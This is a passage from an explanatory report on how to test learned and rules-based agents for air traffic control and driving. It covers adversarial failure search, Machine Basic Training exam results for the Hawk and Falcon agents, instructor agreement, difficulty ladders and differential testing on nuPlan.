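Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the tests that every policy fails are impossible to pass, though universal failure doesn't prove it. Testers might therefore learn nothing about the policy from more than 60% of the apparent failures in Space Invaders. They face the same problem of telling an impossible scenario from a weak agent when they make comparisons with rules-based agents.

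In driving tests, the rules must also cover other road users, because a car that swerves into the agent's lane can cause a crash that no driver could prevent. Chu and colleagues describe a search by Mu and colleagues (2024) that excludes crashes that the tested vehicle was not responsible for. For an air traffic agent, the search could require every aircraft to turn and climb no faster than its type allows, enter the sector at the agreed level, and follow instructions after a realistic delay.

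If the rules are too strict, however, they exclude real accidents. A search in which every crew obeys its collision-avoidance system could not produce the Überlingen collision, because one crew there followed the controller's instruction to descend instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) gives the search a higher score for more probable routes to failure. Unusual events remain possible, but each one lowers the score, so a failure that needs one late response ranks above one that needs five.

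### From single failures to regions

Even a plausible failure matters little unless the agent also fails in similar situations, because real traffic is then more likely to produce one of them.

Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate failing runs from successful ones, in order to find what the failing runs have in common. Each path through a tree is a rule about which kinds of state occur during a run. One Cart-Pole rule describes runs in which the cart is near the right-hand edge and the pole leans sharply to the right, without an earlier chance to recover. The agent then has to move the cart right to catch the pole, which takes it off the track. An engineer can understand this rule much more easily than a list of 2,367 failures.

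In Cart-Pole, a median of 98.75% of the runs that the rules flagged as failures did fail, and the rules flagged 98.9% of all failures. But half of the runs in this data were failures. If only one run in a hundred failed and the error rates stayed the same, only about 44% of the flagged runs would be failures. The rules also use states from any point in the run, so a warning might come too late to help.

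Chu and colleagues report that DiCriTest's failures form bands, which they interpret as weaknesses along the edges of stable behaviour. The bands support the idea that failures found by search reveal real regions, but less strongly than they appear to. The method makes small changes to promising scenarios, so its failures will tend to cluster around those scenarios. The figure also compresses many conditions into two dimensions.

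Testers can check whether a cluster of failures is real by drawing new scenarios around it at random. Suppose a search finds that the example agent fails with four aircraft in light wind. The testers draw 60 scenarios with slightly different positions and winds, and the agent fails in 50 of them. They have found a region of failure, although they still don't know how often traffic enters it.

If recorded traffic enters the region in 3 of every 10,000 half-hour periods, traffic in a sector that is open around the clock will enter it about five times a year, with a one-in-three chance of entering it during a four-week trial. The supervising controller should know about the region, even though it hardly changes the agent's average success rate. Recordings may also underestimate the risk, because the agent's instructions might take aircraft into the region more often than the controllers' did.

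The Atari results suggest that such a finding may not carry over to a retrained policy. In Breakout, other policies failed only about a quarter of the tests that exposed one policy's weaknesses.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds a repeatable failure shows that the weakness exists, but not how often the agent fails. DiCriTest found failures in about 1% of its ACAS Xu tests because it searched for them, while the comparison implies a rate of about 0.4% for random testing. Neither figure is the failure rate in real flight, because the random tests were spread evenly over the scenario space and real encounters are not.

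A search that finds no failures doesn't bound the failure rate either. The formula for clean runs doesn't apply to it, and the search might have spent every attempt in the wrong part of the space. DiCriTest's tests of ACAS Xu reached 135 boxes on the study's coverage measure, compared with 303 for random testing.

KataGo improved by playing against versions of itself, so its training was a long search for ways to beat KataGo. It played tens of millions of games without learning to defend against the ring. An attacker trained for a different goal then found the weakness.

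Testers can measure how good their search is by running it on an older policy with known pockets of failure and counting how many it finds. If it misses most of them, an empty result on the new policy means very little. If it finds nearly all of them, an empty result suggests that the new policy has few weaknesses of the same kind, but the testers still need random runs to bound the failure rate.

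## What does a training course for humans add as a test?

In most of the tests so far, a program checked whether each run succeeded. Machine Basic Training relies on expert judgement instead. Its exercises come from a course for human controllers, and training specialists designed them to assess particular skills.

### The course for human trainees

All new trainees at NATS's college take a five-month course called Area Basic. In the classroom they study law, weather, aircraft performance and radio discipline. They also control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises, while an instructor guides them and another person plays the pilots over a voice link. The trainees watch a radar display and record their instructions on paper strips. The exercises are set in Medway, a fictional sector that NATS designed to be challenging. Trainees who pass go on to advanced training, so even a human who passes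 is still far from being allowed to control real traffic.

The course's legal basis is UK Regulation 2015/340, which sets out what controllers must learn. The Civil Aviation Authority's CAP 794 document sorts these requirements by type of air traffic control, and NATS links each one to a lesson or test in an internal index. According to Carvell and colleagues, the index contains 39 objectives, such as identifying separation problems, that instructors measure in practical exercises. Machine Basic Training leaves out the written and oral examinations, in which trainees show their knowledge of subjects like aviation law.

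A regulator can therefore trace a practical grade back to a legal requirement, which would be hard to do for a set of probe scenarios. But the requirements describe what a human trainee needs to demonstrate. A trainee who can handle an exercise can also handle it with every track rotated by ten degrees, so a college has little reason to test both versions, but a neural network might handle only one of them.

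### What the machine version leaves out

Bluebird's researchers adapted the course in 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors. They kept four of its six areas of competence.

| Competence | What instructors look for | Assessed in agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Aircraft stay apart, and would do so without further instructions | Yes |
| Controlling | Accurate turns, well-timed climbs and descents | Yes |
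| Planning | Early plans that allow for later traffic | Yes |
| Coordination | Aircraft leave the sector at the agreed point and level | Yes, with the agreements fixed in advance |
| Communication | Correct phrases and good management of the radio frequency | No |
| Human factors | Attitude to training and recovery from mistakes | No |

The researchers also wrote a more detailed list of criteria, with 39 in scope, three partly in scope and 22 out of scope. Nearly half of those in scope concern controlling. Seven concern safety, including separate criteria for aircraft catching up with each other, crossing tracks and flying towards each other. Testers could use these three situations as starting points for probe scenarios.

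The exclusions limit what a pass would mean. Allowing for wind is only partly in scope, and testers can switch the wind off if an agent can't cope with it. Agents don't have to negotiate with neighbouring sectors to resolve conflicts, or check that pilots repeat instructions correctly. They can send several instructions at once, whereas a controller has to say them one at a time. Two agents could therefore pass the same exercises under different conditions, so a tester who adds a pass to the map needs to record the settings with it.

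### Practice exercises and examinations

The course has 31 formative exercises, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, and they become harder as it goes on. Developers can run an agent through them as often as they like, and instructors can watch and comment as they would with a trainee.

The summative exercises remain hidden until the examination, which consists of three thirty-minute runs. An instructor watches each run and grades every competence in a written report as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. "Mostly" allows for minor errors, while "partly" means significant errors and cause for concern.

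A certified assessor then reads all the reports together and rates each competence satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent must be satisfactory in all four to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, but NATS expects human trainees to get mostly full marks, and the assessor examines the reasons for anything less. A candidate is unlikely to fail for a small, isolated error but may fail for a repeated error or a flaw in technique.

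A trainee works through about 30 formative (practice) exercises in five months, but a reinforcement-learning agent could train on each one thousands of times. High marks might then show only that the policy fits those particular starting positions. Developers who want to use the exercises as a test have to keep some of them out of training.

### How well do instructors agree?

The grades depend on expert judgement, so Carvell and colleagues checked whether different instructors gave similar grades. They replayed 19 runs of about thirty minutes each, some by human trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors graded each run independently.

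The researchers summarised the instructors' agreement in two ways. Spearman's correlation, which compares how two instructors rank the runs, averaged 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64.

These are not two independent pieces of evidence. With complete rankings and no ties, k instructors with an average Spearman correlation of r have

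W = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With seven instructors and a correlation of 0.59, W is 0.65, almost exactly the reported value. Even seven instructors who graded at random would average a W of about 0.14.

The agreement is real but only moderate. It was clearly higher than when the researchers shuffled each run's grades at random, but squaring 0.59 gives 0.35, so one instructor's ranking accounts for roughly a third of the variation in another's. Averaging several instructors would be more reliable. If 0.59 is the reliability of a single instructor, a standard formula gives 0.81 for the average of three and 0.91 for seven.

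An examination with one instructor per run lacks that advantage, although the written reports help because the assessor can check whether the evidence supports the grade. Two instructors could also rank every run in the same order and still disagree about which ones are good enough. Carvell and colleagues report that individual grades were usually close to the most common grade, but they don't report how often two assessors would reach the same final verdict.

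Instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded humans, even though an agent's unfamiliar style could have confused them. However, these agents followed rules or optimised their plans. A learned policy that issues dozens of small corrections, as Bluebird's published avoidance agent does, might be harder to grade.

### Results for Hawk and Falcon

Bluebird has published results for two agents. The rules-based agent, Hawk, uses a decision tree that its developers built from expert interviews, training materials and instructors' comments on practice exercises. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and reduces the time they spend below cruising level. The optimisation-based agent, Falcon, represents each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints and levels. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies these plans in search of ones that are safe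 and efficient and that end at the agreed exit.

Both agents took the examination in January 2025, and Hawk took it again in August after its developers revised its rules. The table shows whether the assessor found each competence satisfactory.

| Agent | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
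| Revised Hawk, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two agents' scores differ because of their designs. Falcon got full marks for coordination because its developers made the agreed exit a constraint that every plan has to meet. Hawk scored higher for controlling because its rules came partly from controllers, so instructors recognised its techniques. Falcon's highly optimised paths looked less like the orderly, repeatable methods that the college teaches. Instructors might therefore mark down an unusual solution even if it is safe. But orderliness is also useful in a supervised trial, because a controller has only seconds to understand a recommendation.

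The reports were specific enough to guide repairs. Across two of the January exercises, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their exit levels, one by so much that it involved two other sectors. The assessor noted that Hawk did not try to have that aircraft circle while it changed height. After the revision, every aircraft reached its exit level. The assessor had also found Hawk's plans too short-term, so the developers changed its rules to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, the assessor reported seeing Hawk do this.

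It is less certain how far these improvements extend beyond the examination. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three summative exercises, so Hawk probably controlled the same traffic both times, and its developers revised it after reading detailed reports on the first attempt. The new rules are general and may well help with other traffic, but fresh exercises would be much better evidence. Fresh exercises matter even more for a learned agent, because its developers could improve its grade by adding training scenarios that resemble the reported mistakes, without making it more competent elsewhere. Bluebird plans to release an open sector with both hand-made and automatically generated scenarios, which could supply more unseen exercises.

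### Why Safety was unsatisfactory when no aircraft came too close

Neither agent lost separation in the reported examinations, but both failed Safety because they did not always ensure separation. Ensuring separation means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the weather or the pilots' response times differ from what the agent expected.

Suppose an aircraft at 28,000 feet needs to climb to 34,000. Another is flying level at 32,000 feet, and the two will come within five nautical miles of each other in three minutes. If the first aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will be at 34,000 feet by then, a comfortable 2,000 feet above the other. An agent that clears it straight to 34,000 feet will usually keep the two apart.

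But if the aircraft climbs at only 1,500 feet a minute, it will be 500 feet above the other when they meet. A delay of more than thirty seconds before the climb also breaks the 1,000-foot minimum. A controller would typically clear the aircraft to 31,000 feet first and let it continue climbing once the two have passed. That instruction is safe whether the aircraft climbs quickly, slowly or not at all.

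If the testers want an envelope for ensured separation, they need a stricter score than the number of times aircraft lose separation, and a program can calculate part of it. After each instruction, the testers could copy the simulation and run the copies forward without further instructions, using different climb rates, winds and pilot delays. If aircraft lose separation in any copy, the instruction was not fail-safe. The testers would have to limit how far ahead the copies run, because almost any busy sector will eventually produce a conflict if nobody controls it.

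Bluebird's twin already calculates what its developers call assured-safety indicators and counts losses of separation. Testers can check such a program against the instructors' reports. If an instructor notes six failures to ensure separation and the program finds two, its score is too lenient.

The distinction also matters during training, because a reward that depends only on the distances between aircraft gives the same credit to a fail-safe climb and a lucky one. A policy could collect nearly all of that reward and still fail Safety in the same way as Hawk and Falcon.

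### A failure caused by processing speed

An examination tests an agent as it runs on the day, including its hardware. Richard Cannon, a principal researcher at NATS, gives an example in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for CANSO, the trade body of air navigation providers. The team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could respond in real time while an instructor watched. The agent then reacted quickly but sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, which caused it to fail.

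Cannon says that the assessment and other analysis confirmed the agent's underlying design was solid, and that the problem was processing power. The team therefore planned to speed up the code and enter the agent again. His explanation is plausible, but the version examined had the shorter planning horizon, so only another examination could show whether the full version would pass.

Cannon doesn't name the agent. Falcon fits the description of an agent that has to search for long plans, but Hawk failed Coordination in January and retook the examination in August.

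A small policy network is unlikely to have this particular problem, because it can choose an action almost instantly.

### Learned agents have no published grade yet

Carvell and colleagues did not assess a learned agent. By January 2026, Bluebird had five agents that its researchers considered mature, including reinforcement-learning agents, but *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* reports examinations only for the rules-based and optimisation-based ones.

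Another paper from the project, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), says its agent "will be evaluated" with Machine Basic Training but gives no result. Its four assessment areas include interpretability instead of controlling. If examiners use different lists for different agents, a pass won't always mean the same thing.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* also asks whether the framework would need to change for a learned agent, and what would count as an explanation from one. A human trainee can tell an instructor why they turned an aircraft. Hawk's developers can point to the rule behind an instruction, and Falcon can display its plan. A simple policy network outputs only probabilities for its next action, so an instructor would have to infer any plan from its behaviour.

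### Does passing one exercise predict the next?

An examination tests a sample of the situations a trainee could face. When a trainee handles three exercises well, the assessor infers that the trainee could handle other traffic of similar difficulty. This is reasonable for people, who usually learn general methods. Someone who can separate two crossing aircraft at 30,000 feet can almost certainly do it at 32,000.

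Ofsted, which inspects education and training in England, found that nearly all the college's apprentices progress to live training (NATS, 2026). This is some evidence that trainees carry their skills forward, but it doesn't directly test the examination, because people who fail it can't show how they would have done with live traffic.

For a learned agent, developers have to establish the connection by experiment. One way is to compare the results of several trained policies at neighbouring levels of the course. The table gives an invented result for 20 policies.

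| | Pass level 4 | Fail level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass level 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Fail level 3 | 6 | 2 |

Three quarters of the policies that pass level 3 also pass level 4, but so do three quarters of those that fail level 3. In this sample, the result at level 3 therefore provides no information about the result at level 4. If the course were a perfect ladder, every policy that passed a level would also have passed all the easier ones, and the testers could describe its competence by the highest level it passed.

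### Ten levels from animal experiments

The test levels in *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) are far from a perfect ladder. The paper presents a simulated arena where agents look for food while avoiding hazards. Its test set adapts experiments from animal behaviour research into 900 tasks, made up of ten levels of 30 tasks with three variants of each task.

The researchers compared six agents with 59 children aged six to ten. One agent acted at random, one followed hand-written rules and four used reinforcement learning. The table shows the odds of passing at each level relative to the first level, averaged over the agents and children in a statistical model.

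| Level | Main challenge | Odds relative to level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find food in an open arena | 1.00 |
| 2 | Choose between rewards | 1.38 |
| 3 | Get around obstacles | 1.05 |
| 4 | Avoid hazards | 0.96 |
| 5 | Infer where food is, or get it down from a support | 0.56 |
| 6 | Do earlier tasks with new colours and other features | 1.77 |
| 7 | Do earlier tasks while the lights go out | 1.06 |
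| 8 | Remember food that has gone out of sight | 0.30 |
| 9 | Compare quantities | 0.18 |
| 10 | Move objects to reach food | 0.37 |

The order of the levels partly reflects their difficulty, since the last three are much harder than the first. But level 6 is the easiest, and level 9 is harder than level 10. The differences between level 1 and levels 3, 4 and 7 could be due to chance. An examiner who stopped testing agents after they failed level 5 would miss level 6, where they were most likely to succeed.

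The order of difficulty can also differ between agents. The hand-written agent was competitive at level 7, where the lights go out. It detects objects with simulated rays instead of camera images, so darkness may have made little difference. In air traffic, a heavy workload makes an exercise hard for a human partly because the controller has to speak to each aircraft in turn. An agent that sends all its instructions at once might do well on the same exercise and do badly on one that instructors consider routine.

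Success at level 1 was a poor guide to overall ability. The two best agents, which had finished first and second in a competition, did better than the children at that level, but over the whole test set the children's odds of passing were about twice as high.

Practice on the course did not guarantee success either. Voudouris and colleagues trained agents with two standard methods, PPO and Dreamer-v3, on one variant of every task and then tested them on all three variants, so the agents had already practised a third of the test tasks. Even so, PPO did no better than random actions, and both PPO and Dreamer-v3 did worse than the two competition agents, whose developers had not seen the tasks.

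Another Animal-AI experiment shows that an agent can train on every stage of a course and still fail the test at the end. Agents had to press a button to release food. Some trained only on the full task, while others began directly in front of the button and then started from further away in five stages. Dreamer-v3 did significantly better after this graded training. PPO learned to solve some layouts with it, but its final results were still not significantly better than those of random actions.

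### Inferring separate abilities

When an agent fails a level, its grade doesn't show which part of the task caused the failure. An agent might fail to find food behind a wall because it doesn't remember the food or because it can't get around the wall. If it reaches visible food behind similar walls, a memory problem is more likely.

Burden and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring capabilities from task performance with Bayesian triangulation*, make this kind of comparison with measurement layouts. These are statistical models that infer an agent's abilities from its results and from the demands of each task. A simple layout with two abilities, a₁ and a₂, and two matching demands, d₁ and d₂, could be

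P(success) = σ(a₁ − d₁) × σ(a₂ − d₂).

Here σ is the logistic curve, which gives 50% when an ability equals the demand and approaches 100% as the ability rises further above it. In this model, an agent that meets each of two demands 90% of the time succeeds in 81% of tasks that require both.

Such a model can predict an agent's results on combinations of demands that the agent hasn't encountered, which an average grade can't do. But the prediction depends on the model's structure. A layout that treated traffic and wind as separate demands would predict that the invented agent succeeds in about 96% of runs with six aircraft in a 120-knot wind, when the true rate is 69%. Testers need some exercises that combine the two demands to discover this error.

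To build a layout for Machine Basic Training, the testers would label each exercise with its demands, such as the number of aircraft, the type of conflict and the amount of climbing traffic. The 31 practice exercises probably vary many of these demands together, because instructors designed them to teach people rather than to separate the effects of each demand. The testers could fill the gaps with the twin's scenario generator, which can vary traffic density, conflict geometry and weather independently.

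### Ladders that change one condition

Predicting the next level is easier when the levels differ mainly in one way. *Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Theile, Zapata Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to fly a simulated drone that must photograph every target area on a map without entering no-fly zones. A difficulty setting between 0.1 and 1 determined the size of the map, up to two kilometres on a side.

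After training, the researchers tested three agents at different difficulties. The success rates of all three fell gradually as the maps grew, so success on one size of map was a useful guide to success on a slightly larger one. The agents had trained on maps of every size in this range, which probably helped. The researchers also show the agents completing two hand-designed maps, but these are example flights rather than measured success rates.

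The method that set the difficulty during training could also help testers. After each run, the program updates a progress score p:

p_new = τsd + (1 − τ)p.

In this formula, d is the difficulty, s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and τ controls how quickly the score p changes. The next difficulty is p/0.8, limited to the permitted range. If the agent succeeds at a rate r, the score moves towards rd, which makes the next difficulty rd/0.8. The difficulty therefore rises when the success rate is above 80% and falls when it is below, so it settles near the level at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time.

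That boundary keeps moving while a policy is in training. One of the three agents suddenly got worse after about 2.5 million steps, and the program then gave it smaller maps. The agent also had occasional setbacks after reaching the largest maps. A pass earned during training may therefore not apply to the final policy. With a frozen policy, testers could use the same rule to roughly locate the boundary. If the required success rate were 99%, they would have to average the score over many hundreds of runs, because failures near the boundary would be rare.

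METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a time-based ladder for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by generating text and computer commands. It orders tasks, many of them in software, by how long they take skilled people. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results to find the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is several times shorter for the same model.

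A calculation shows why the two can be so far apart. Suppose a model's 50% horizon is four hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the task length must be halved twice, to one hour. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about two and a half minutes. As with the invented agent's aircraft limit, the boundary depends on the required success rate.

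Before relying on a policy's examination grade, testers could check whether its results on some of the college's exercises predict its results on others. They would keep all 31 exercises out of its training, run many variants of 20 of them, and use the results to predict its success rates on the other 11. Then they would run those 11 and compare the results with the predictions. If the predictions were close, the assessor would have some reason to infer from three successful exercises that the policy could handle others like them. If the policy failed an exercise with a predicted success rate of 99%, the testers would have found a condition missing from their list of demands.

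## What does comparison with a rules-based agent show?

When a policy fails an exercise, testers can't tell from the failure alone whether the policy is weak or the exercise is too hard. They can learn more by running a second agent on the same exercise. Software engineers call this differential testing. They give two independently built programs the same input and investigate whenever the results differ. A rules-based agent suits this role because its developers can trace each of its instructions back to a rule.

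Every scenario then has one of four results.

| Learned agent | Rules-based agent | What this suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The scenario is solvable and may be easy | Count it towards both success rates |
| Fails | Passes | Simple rules are enough, so the learned agent has a defect | Rerun it and test similar scenarios |
| Passes | Fails | The learned agent can do something the rules can't | Check that it passed by a sound method |
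| Fails | Fails | The scenario is impossible, both agents are weak, or they share a fault | Look for a solution by other means |

### An example with 400 scenarios

Suppose the invented agent and a rules-based agent both control the same 400 scenarios.

| | Rules-based agent passes | Rules-based agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Learned agent passes | 340 | 36 |
| Learned agent fails | 12 | 12 |

The learned agent succeeds in 94% of the scenarios and the rules-based agent in 88%. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the testers can use McNemar's test, which ignores every scenario where the two agents had the same result. That leaves 48. If the agents were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. If only the learned agent fails in b scenarios and only the rules-based agent fails in c, the test statistic is

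(b − c)² / (b + c) = (12 − 36)² / 48 = 12.

If the two agents were equally good, a value this high would occur in about one comparison in 2,000 (p ≈ 0.0005), so the learned agent is very likely better on traffic like this.

But the test only compares the agents with each other. At 94%, the learned agent is still well short of the required 99%, and it failed to keep the aircraft apart in 12 scenarios where simple rules succeeded. Those scenarios are clearly solvable, so the failures are defects in its envelope, no matter how many other scenarios it handles better than the rules do.

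The next step is to see what the 12 scenarios have in common. Suppose 40 of the 400 scenarios involve one aircraft catching up with another, and nine of the 12 are among them. The learned agent then succeeds in at most 31 of those 40, or 78%. The testers would then have good reason to leave such traffic out of the envelope, and they could not have guessed this from the overall success rate.

Some of the 12 failures may be bad luck. An agent that failed 3% of the time in all conditions would also fail about 12 scenarios out of 400. To check, the testers can run both agents 20 more times on each of the 12 scenarios, with new winds and pilot delays. If the learned agent fails 15 of the 20 runs and the rules-based agent fails none, the defect is real. If the learned agent fails only once, the original result was probably chance.

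### Why both agents should face the same random events

The testers could have given each agent its own set of 400 random scenarios. One agent might then have drawn more late pilots or stronger winds than the other, and this would add noise to the comparison. When both agents face the same events, much of that noise cancels out. If A and B are the two agents' results in a scenario, the variance of the difference between them is

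Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The last term measures how far the agents tend to succeed and fail together. With separate scenarios it is zero. In the example it is positive, which reduces the standard error of the six-point difference from 2.0 percentage points to 1.7. The testers would need about 560 separate scenarios per agent to get the same precision. The gain is modest because these two agents often fail in different places, and it would be larger for agents with more similar weaknesses. With separate scenarios, the testers also could not find the 12 defects, because they would never see both agents in the same situation.

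*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* reports that the scenario generator in Bluebird's twin uses seeds, so testers can recreate the same scenario for every agent. But a shared seed may not keep random events matched once the run starts. If the simulator draws the next random number whenever a pilot receives an instruction, an agent that issues 80 instructions will move through the sequence much faster than one that issues ten, and the two will soon face pilots who respond differently. If the wind depends on the same sequence, it will differ too. Testers can prevent this by using a separate sequence for the wind and for each pilot, and by fixing in advance how long each pilot would take to respond at each moment.

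### Scenarios that nobody could solve

The 12 scenarios that both agents fail are the hardest to interpret. If they are all impossible, the testers should remove them, and the learned agent's success rate rises to 376 out of 388, or about 97%. The McNemar statistic stays at 12 because it uses only the scenarios where the two agents' results differ. But the testers can't remove a scenario just because both agents failed it, or they would also remove evidence of weaknesses the agents share.

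Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, use a planner to decide which tasks are possible. Their tool, AIProbe, works in three steps:

1. It generates 10,000 varied tasks, spreading the values of each condition evenly over its range.
2. A planner looks for a safe sequence of actions that completes each task. It has the same actions as the agent but knows nothing about the agent's policy, and it tries out its plans in the simulator.
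3. AIProbe runs the agent on the tasks that the planner solved. If the agent fails one of these, AIProbe counts an agent error. If the planner finds no solution, it blames the task.

The researchers chose five test domains, including the collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu and the landmark task CoopNavi. In Flappy Bird, a bird flies through gaps between pipes, and in Lava, an agent crosses a grid without stepping on lava tiles. The planner couldn't handle the fifth, BipedalWalker, because the domain's physics engine doesn't always give the same result for the same actions. The table shows averages over ten repetitions for the other four, with the standard version of each agent.

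| Domain | Tasks with a solution | Tasks judged impossible | Agent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 25 | 263 |
| CoopNavi | 9,939 | 48 | 98 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 |
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 |

The case for the method is clearest in Lava. The agent solved every solvable task there, but a tester who counted every failure would have reported a failure rate of 68%.

The other results are less clear. In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks, so it is unclear whether the agent should have solved them. Even when the planner judged a task impossible, it may only have stopped searching. In a separate comparison with a limit of 30 minutes per task, AIProbe's planner judged 817 Flappy Bird tasks impossible, while a more systematic search could rule out only 20. The ACAS Xu count is also questionable, because elsewhere the paper gives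 the standard agent's total failures as 54 in one place and 483 in another.

Mehta and colleagues also tested agents with deliberate defects. In CoopNavi, hiding the other agents' positions raised the number of errors from 98 to 4,688. But in ACAS Xu, hiding the distance to the other aircraft lowered it from 263 to 120. The researchers explain that the defective agents flew faster and covered more ground, which happened to avoid collisions. A low error count therefore doesn't prove that a policy is sound.

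For air traffic, a planner like this has an unfair advantage because it can try an instruction, see what happens and go back. It might find a solution that works only because one pilot will respond 25 seconds late, which no controller could have known. A learned agent that misses this solution isn't defective. The testers could instead require a plan that works under, say, 95 of 100 different draws of the wind and pilot delays. Bluebird's optimisation-based agent, Falcon, already searches for plans and could be a starting point, although its failure to find one would not prove that none exists.

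### A careful driver as the reference

A solution can also exist that no one has a fair chance of finding in time. Road regulators face this problem when an automated car hits a vehicle that swerved in front of it. Under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, the system should avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could have avoided. The regulation's guidance includes a model of that driver. When another car begins to cut in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, then another 0.6 seconds to reach a full deceleration of 0.774 g.

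Testers can use these numbers to calculate which collisions were preventable. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second and the other car keeps a steady speed, the model driver covers 11.5 metres of the gap before braking begins and needs about 21 metres in total. A collision with a car that cuts in 18 metres ahead therefore counts as unpreventable. If the model driver started braking half a second sooner, it would need only 16 metres, and the same collision would count as preventable.

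A later amendment added a second model, in which the driver begins to slow gently as the risk builds instead of waiting for an emergency. This driver can avoid some collisions that the original one can't. Whether a collision is evidence of a weak agent or an impossible scenario therefore depends partly on how much skill the regulator expects.

An equivalent model controller would take a set time to notice a conflict, speak each instruction and wait for the pilot to act. Suppose a planner solves eight of the 12 scenarios that both agents failed, and the model controller solves three of those eight. Failing those three shows a defect in both agents, because ordinary careful control would have been enough. The other five require unusual skill or foresight, so the testers have to decide whether the trial demands it. The four that the planner couldn't solve are probably impossible.

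### Rules and learning on the nuPlan benchmark

Learned agents have compared poorly with rules-based ones before. nuPlan is a driving benchmark that recreates 15-second situations from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It scores each run from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, speed and distance from danger, and usually gives zero for a collision that was the planner's fault. The other cars repeat their recorded movements in one version of the benchmark and react to the planner's car in the other.

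Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared learned planners with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule for following traffic that was more than twenty years old. It sets the car's acceleration to

a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²),

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the desired gap. The constants a and δ control how hard the car accelerates. The car speeds up on an open road and brakes as the gap shrinks.

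In reactive traffic, IDM scored 77 and the best learned planner 72. The researchers then extended the rule into a planner called PDM-Closed, which scored 92. It simulates 15 combinations of five target speeds and three positions in the lane for four seconds each, chooses the one with the highest score, and brakes hard if it predicts a collision within two seconds. A hybrid version won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams, but its learned part only adjusted the plan beyond the next two seconds, so it drove the car exactly as PDM-Closed did.

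Most earlier studies had compared learned planners only with each other, so they could not have shown that an old rule did better. But the learned planners in this comparison had trained by imitating human drivers, so the result provides little evidence about reinforcement learning.

Learned planners have improved a great deal since then. The table shows scores on the same 1,118 scenarios, taken from Dauner and colleagues and three later papers: *CaRL* (2025), *G2DP* (2026) and *Mosaic* by Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026).

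| Planner | Type | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| PlanCNN, best learned planner in 2023 | Imitation | 73 | 72 |
| Flow Planner | Imitation | 90.4 | 83.3 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL, tuned for nuPlan | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 93.1 |
| GIGAFLOW | Reinforcement learning | Not reported | 93.8 |
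| FlowDrive\* | Learned, with rules added | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Mosaic | Chooses between FlowDrive\* and PDM-Closed | 95.6 | 94.2 |

Planners trained by reinforcement learning have now overtaken PDM-Closed by one or two points. CaRL did so only after its developers changed its reward to match the benchmark's scoring and doubled its training. Without those changes, it would have scored about 91 in both kinds of traffic, slightly less than PDM-Closed. But PDM-Closed had a similar advantage, since its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's. *MDG* (2025) therefore marks PDM-Closed as a method with prior knowledge of the scoring.

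Rules-based planners still do well in unusual situations. On interPlan, a set of scenarios designed to differ from ordinary driving data, Le Large and colleagues report scores of 41.2 for the rules-based PDM-Closed and 37.0 for the learned FlowDrive. Their system, Mosaic, scored 54.1 by choosing between a rules-based plan and a learned one at every step. On the standard scenarios, it also had at least 26% fewer runs with a score of zero than either planner alone. If both planners had always failed in the same situations, choosing between them would probably have helped much less.

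The averages in the table don't show this. FlowDrive\* and PDM-Closed each caused 25 collisions in the standard scenarios, but that total doesn't show whether they collided in the same scenarios. A paired table of passes and failures would be more useful than a ranking for defining an envelope.

### When the traffic follows the same rules as the baseline

PDM-Closed had a less obvious advantage in reactive traffic. It extends IDM, which also controls the other cars there, so it was driving among cars that followed its own basic rule. Dauner and colleagues acknowledged that these cars are unrealistically passive and keep strictly to the centre of their lanes.

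*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with cars controlled by a neural network trained on real driving. The table shows how the scores changed on randomly chosen scenarios and on a harder set.

| Planner | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
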